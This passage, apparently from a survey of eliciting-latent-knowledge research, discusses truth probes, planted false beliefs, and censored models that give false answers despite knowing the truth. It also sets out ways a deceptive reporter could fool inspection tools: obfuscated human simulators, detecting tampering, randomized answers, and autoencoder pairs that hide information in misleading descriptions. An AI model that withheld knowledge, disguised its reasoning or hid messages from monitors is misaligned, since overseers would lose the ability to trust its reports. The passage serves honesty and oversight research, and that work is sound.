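*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to testing what a model knows about the world. It compares a probe for truth with a probe that separates what people in some past era believed from what they considered false. The beliefs were plausible-sounding falsehoods, so they conflict with what the model should know. The two probe directions were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that "people believed this" and "this is true" are different features.

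The two probes point in nearly perpendicular directions, which is encouraging but shows only that they differ. It doesn't show that either has found a belief, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The paper warns that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than whether it is true.

Whether a probe detects a planted falsehood can depend on how the probe was trained. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models to accept false facts. Ordinary truth probes then classified the planted facts as true and the true facts they replaced as false, so a researcher using only those probes would have concluded that the models believed the falsehoods. But when the researchers planted 20 true and 20 false facts in one model and trained probes specifically to find the false ones, the probes caught most of them.

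### Letting the model label its own data

The method that matched true labels on the blog-post task doesn't use probes. Wen and colleagues call it internal coherence maximization. It searches for the set of labels *D* with the highest score

*U*(*D*) = *α* Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, all the other labeled examples) − *I*(*D*)

where *xᵢ* is an example, *yᵢ* its label, *I*(*D*) the number of contradictions among the labels, and *α* a weight. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The contradictions are simple ones, such as marking two different answers to a math problem correct. Without this term, the search could do well by giving every example the same label.

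The search starts with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and occasionally when the score falls, which helps it recover from bad initial labels.

Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones on grade-school math and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The researchers doubted results this good, so they removed the correct labels from their files and reran the experiments. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code.

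They also used the method to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it did about as well as an assistant trained on commercial-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

The TruthfulQA result matters most here, because human belief and truth conflict on its questions and the method found the truth. But the misconceptions it tests are famous, and a model has probably read many corrections of them. The score doesn't favor truth over a consistent set of human beliefs. Suppose there are 100 examples, and the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to each correct label when it sees the others. The log probabilities sum to 100 × ln 0.90 ≈ −10.5. If the model assigned a probability of 0.95 to each label a guard would give, those labels would score −5.1, and the method would choose them instead.

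Canavan and colleagues found this problem in practice. Some methods sorted political claims by leaning rather than by truth, including one that produces labels of similar accuracy with less compute.

### Models that withhold what they know

A good test of honesty methods needs a model that gives false answers despite having the correct information, and researchers usually have to train one for the purpose. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. These models often refuse or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

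Another language model generated 960 questions, and the researchers kept 90 of those that a censored model answered least accurately. An uncensored model supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers might include, and another checked them. The researchers asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, revealed 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73%.

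Two other methods worked well. One put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. The other dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" had evaded the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it. Both also worked on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the falsehoods.

The models were surprisingly good at recognizing their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. But when they instead asked the smaller model to confess to inaccuracies in its last reply, it confessed more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

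Linear probes did about as well as this for the smaller model and somewhat worse for the larger one. They were trained on identical statements that followed either an instruction to be accurate or one to be inaccurate, and this training data contained no censored topics.

These results show that researchers can recover a good deal of withheld knowledge without supplying it. They are weaker evidence about human simulators, because censorship may be a fairly shallow habit. Adding ordinary chat examples to the prompt or fine-tuning on ordinary chat data also made the models more truthful, so some of the methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. If a human simulator had learned to answer every question as a person would, it might have no such habit to disrupt, and it might rate its own false answers as accurate however anyone asked.

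The "Unbiased AI" prompt has another weakness. It asks the model to play a character, and the researchers could check that the character's answers were right. On a question that no human can answer, the character's answer might only be what a well-informed person would believe.

### A simulator in disguise

Researchers could try to recognize the human simulator instead of finding the truth directly. A human simulator has to reason as a person does, so it should contain something like a model of a person. Several entrants in the 2022 prize contest proposed ways to detect this. For example, researchers could train a second model to predict human behavior from the reporter's internal activity, or measure how much they had to change the reporter before it predicted people well. They would penalize the reporter if the second model learned too easily or if the reporter needed too little change.

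The Alignment Research Center answered with a deliberately obfuscated human simulator. Cryptographers study ways to scramble a program so that it gives the same outputs but nobody can learn more from its code than from running it. Many think a strong form of this is possible. A human simulator scrambled this way would give the same answers, but the tests wouldn't find the model of a person inside it. The center thought much simpler disguises would defeat the actual proposals.

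The disguise makes the simulator more complicated, but perhaps still simpler than an honest model. In Christiano's made-up numbers, honest translation takes 10,000 bits and simulating the human answer takes 1,000. If the disguise took another 2,000, the disguised simulator would still be 7,000 bits shorter than the honest model.

Tests that intervene on the model can fail in a similar way. Abram Demski proposed making the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that gets the reporter to answer that the diamond is gone. The researchers would then rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation and ask a person whether the reporter's other answers made sense together. A bad reporter could pass by checking one small part of the predictor for signs of tampering. It would simulate a person as usual unless it found some, in which case it would treat the change as an encoded assumption,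 such as "the diamond is gone", and simulate a person answering under that assumption. Altering that small part is a smaller change than altering everything that depends on the diamond, so the test would select the change the reporter was checking for.

A reporter can pass a simpler test by randomizing its answers. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. The reporter could then use that state as a random seed, pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and describe it. The variation in its answers would be unrelated to what had happened.

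These worst-case stories assume that simulating a person is much simpler than telling the truth. That is probably false if truth is a single direction in the model's internal activity. One reader of Burns's proposal argued that in that case honest answers would be simpler than almost any way of cheating, so using labels with a preference for simplicity might work too. That reader thought the main question was how simply models represent truth, not whether the search for it uses labels.

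Training also gives an ordinary model no incentive to disguise a human simulator unless it penalizes simulators that a test can recognize. This is a reason to use such tests only for inspection. Another reader similarly worried that Burns's approach probably wouldn't hold up if developers trained a model against it, because it relies on incidental properties of networks. Burns agreed that his proposal wasn't robust enough for that, but he thought that even a method used only to read a superhuman model's beliefs would be significant progress.

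### Can faithful explanations stand in for a solution?

A 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong argues that researchers can learn about ELK by studying cases where AI models give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. These failures of faithfulness are already common, and the essay proposes treating them as a small, natural version of the failure to report latent knowledge. An explanation is faithful if the process that produced it was connected to the right part of the model's workings, even if the answer was wrong.

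On this view, a model that always gives the same account has settled on one picture of the world, but that picture may be wrong. The essay suggests asking instead whether models have a true picture that they use to work out what people expect to hear, and whether researchers can trace what happens inside a model that is playing an inaccurate reporter. It acknowledges that solving ELK for GPT-3 would be quite different from solving it for an arbitrary superintelligence, and that the approach assumes some continuity between present and future problems.

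The proposal depends on telling when an explanation is faithful, which is difficult. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of graders with a tool called a natural language autoencoder. One model turns a record of internal activity into a written description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which seems to require descriptions that contain the right information.

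But *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a description can carry the information even when what it says is nonsense. The describing model was first taught to make implausible statements. After training, reconstruction was nearly as accurate as usual, although 99.3% of the statements were still implausible. The two models had evidently learned to communicate in a way that a human reader would misunderstand, much like a reporter that hides messages in its choice of words.

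Methods that replace part of a network with something easier to read have a similar weakness. Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that different algorithms can sort the same list, so a replacement that gives the right outputs may work quite differently from the original.

Some of these tools are useful anyway. *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs* applied autoencoders to models that check other AIs for cheating. On some datasets, the autoencoders' descriptions revealed more of what a monitor had detected than its stated verdict did, but reading the monitor's written reasoning was even more useful.

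Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* comes even closer to the ELK reporter with a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. This oracle could name the secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never state. The researchers had chosen the word, so they could check the answer. Without such a check, an oracle might be guessing from the text the other model had read, as a person would.

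Researchers can avoid depending on human belief by getting the labels from experiments. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe, among other things, which words in a prompt had influenced an answer, and used interpretability methods to produce the correct descriptions. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer some new questions of this kind. This training penalizes a model for giving the explanation people would expect whenever the measurements contradict it. But these measurements concern the model's own workings. They could show that a representation of the guard's belief had influenced the answer about the diamond, though only if researchers had already identified that representation correctly.
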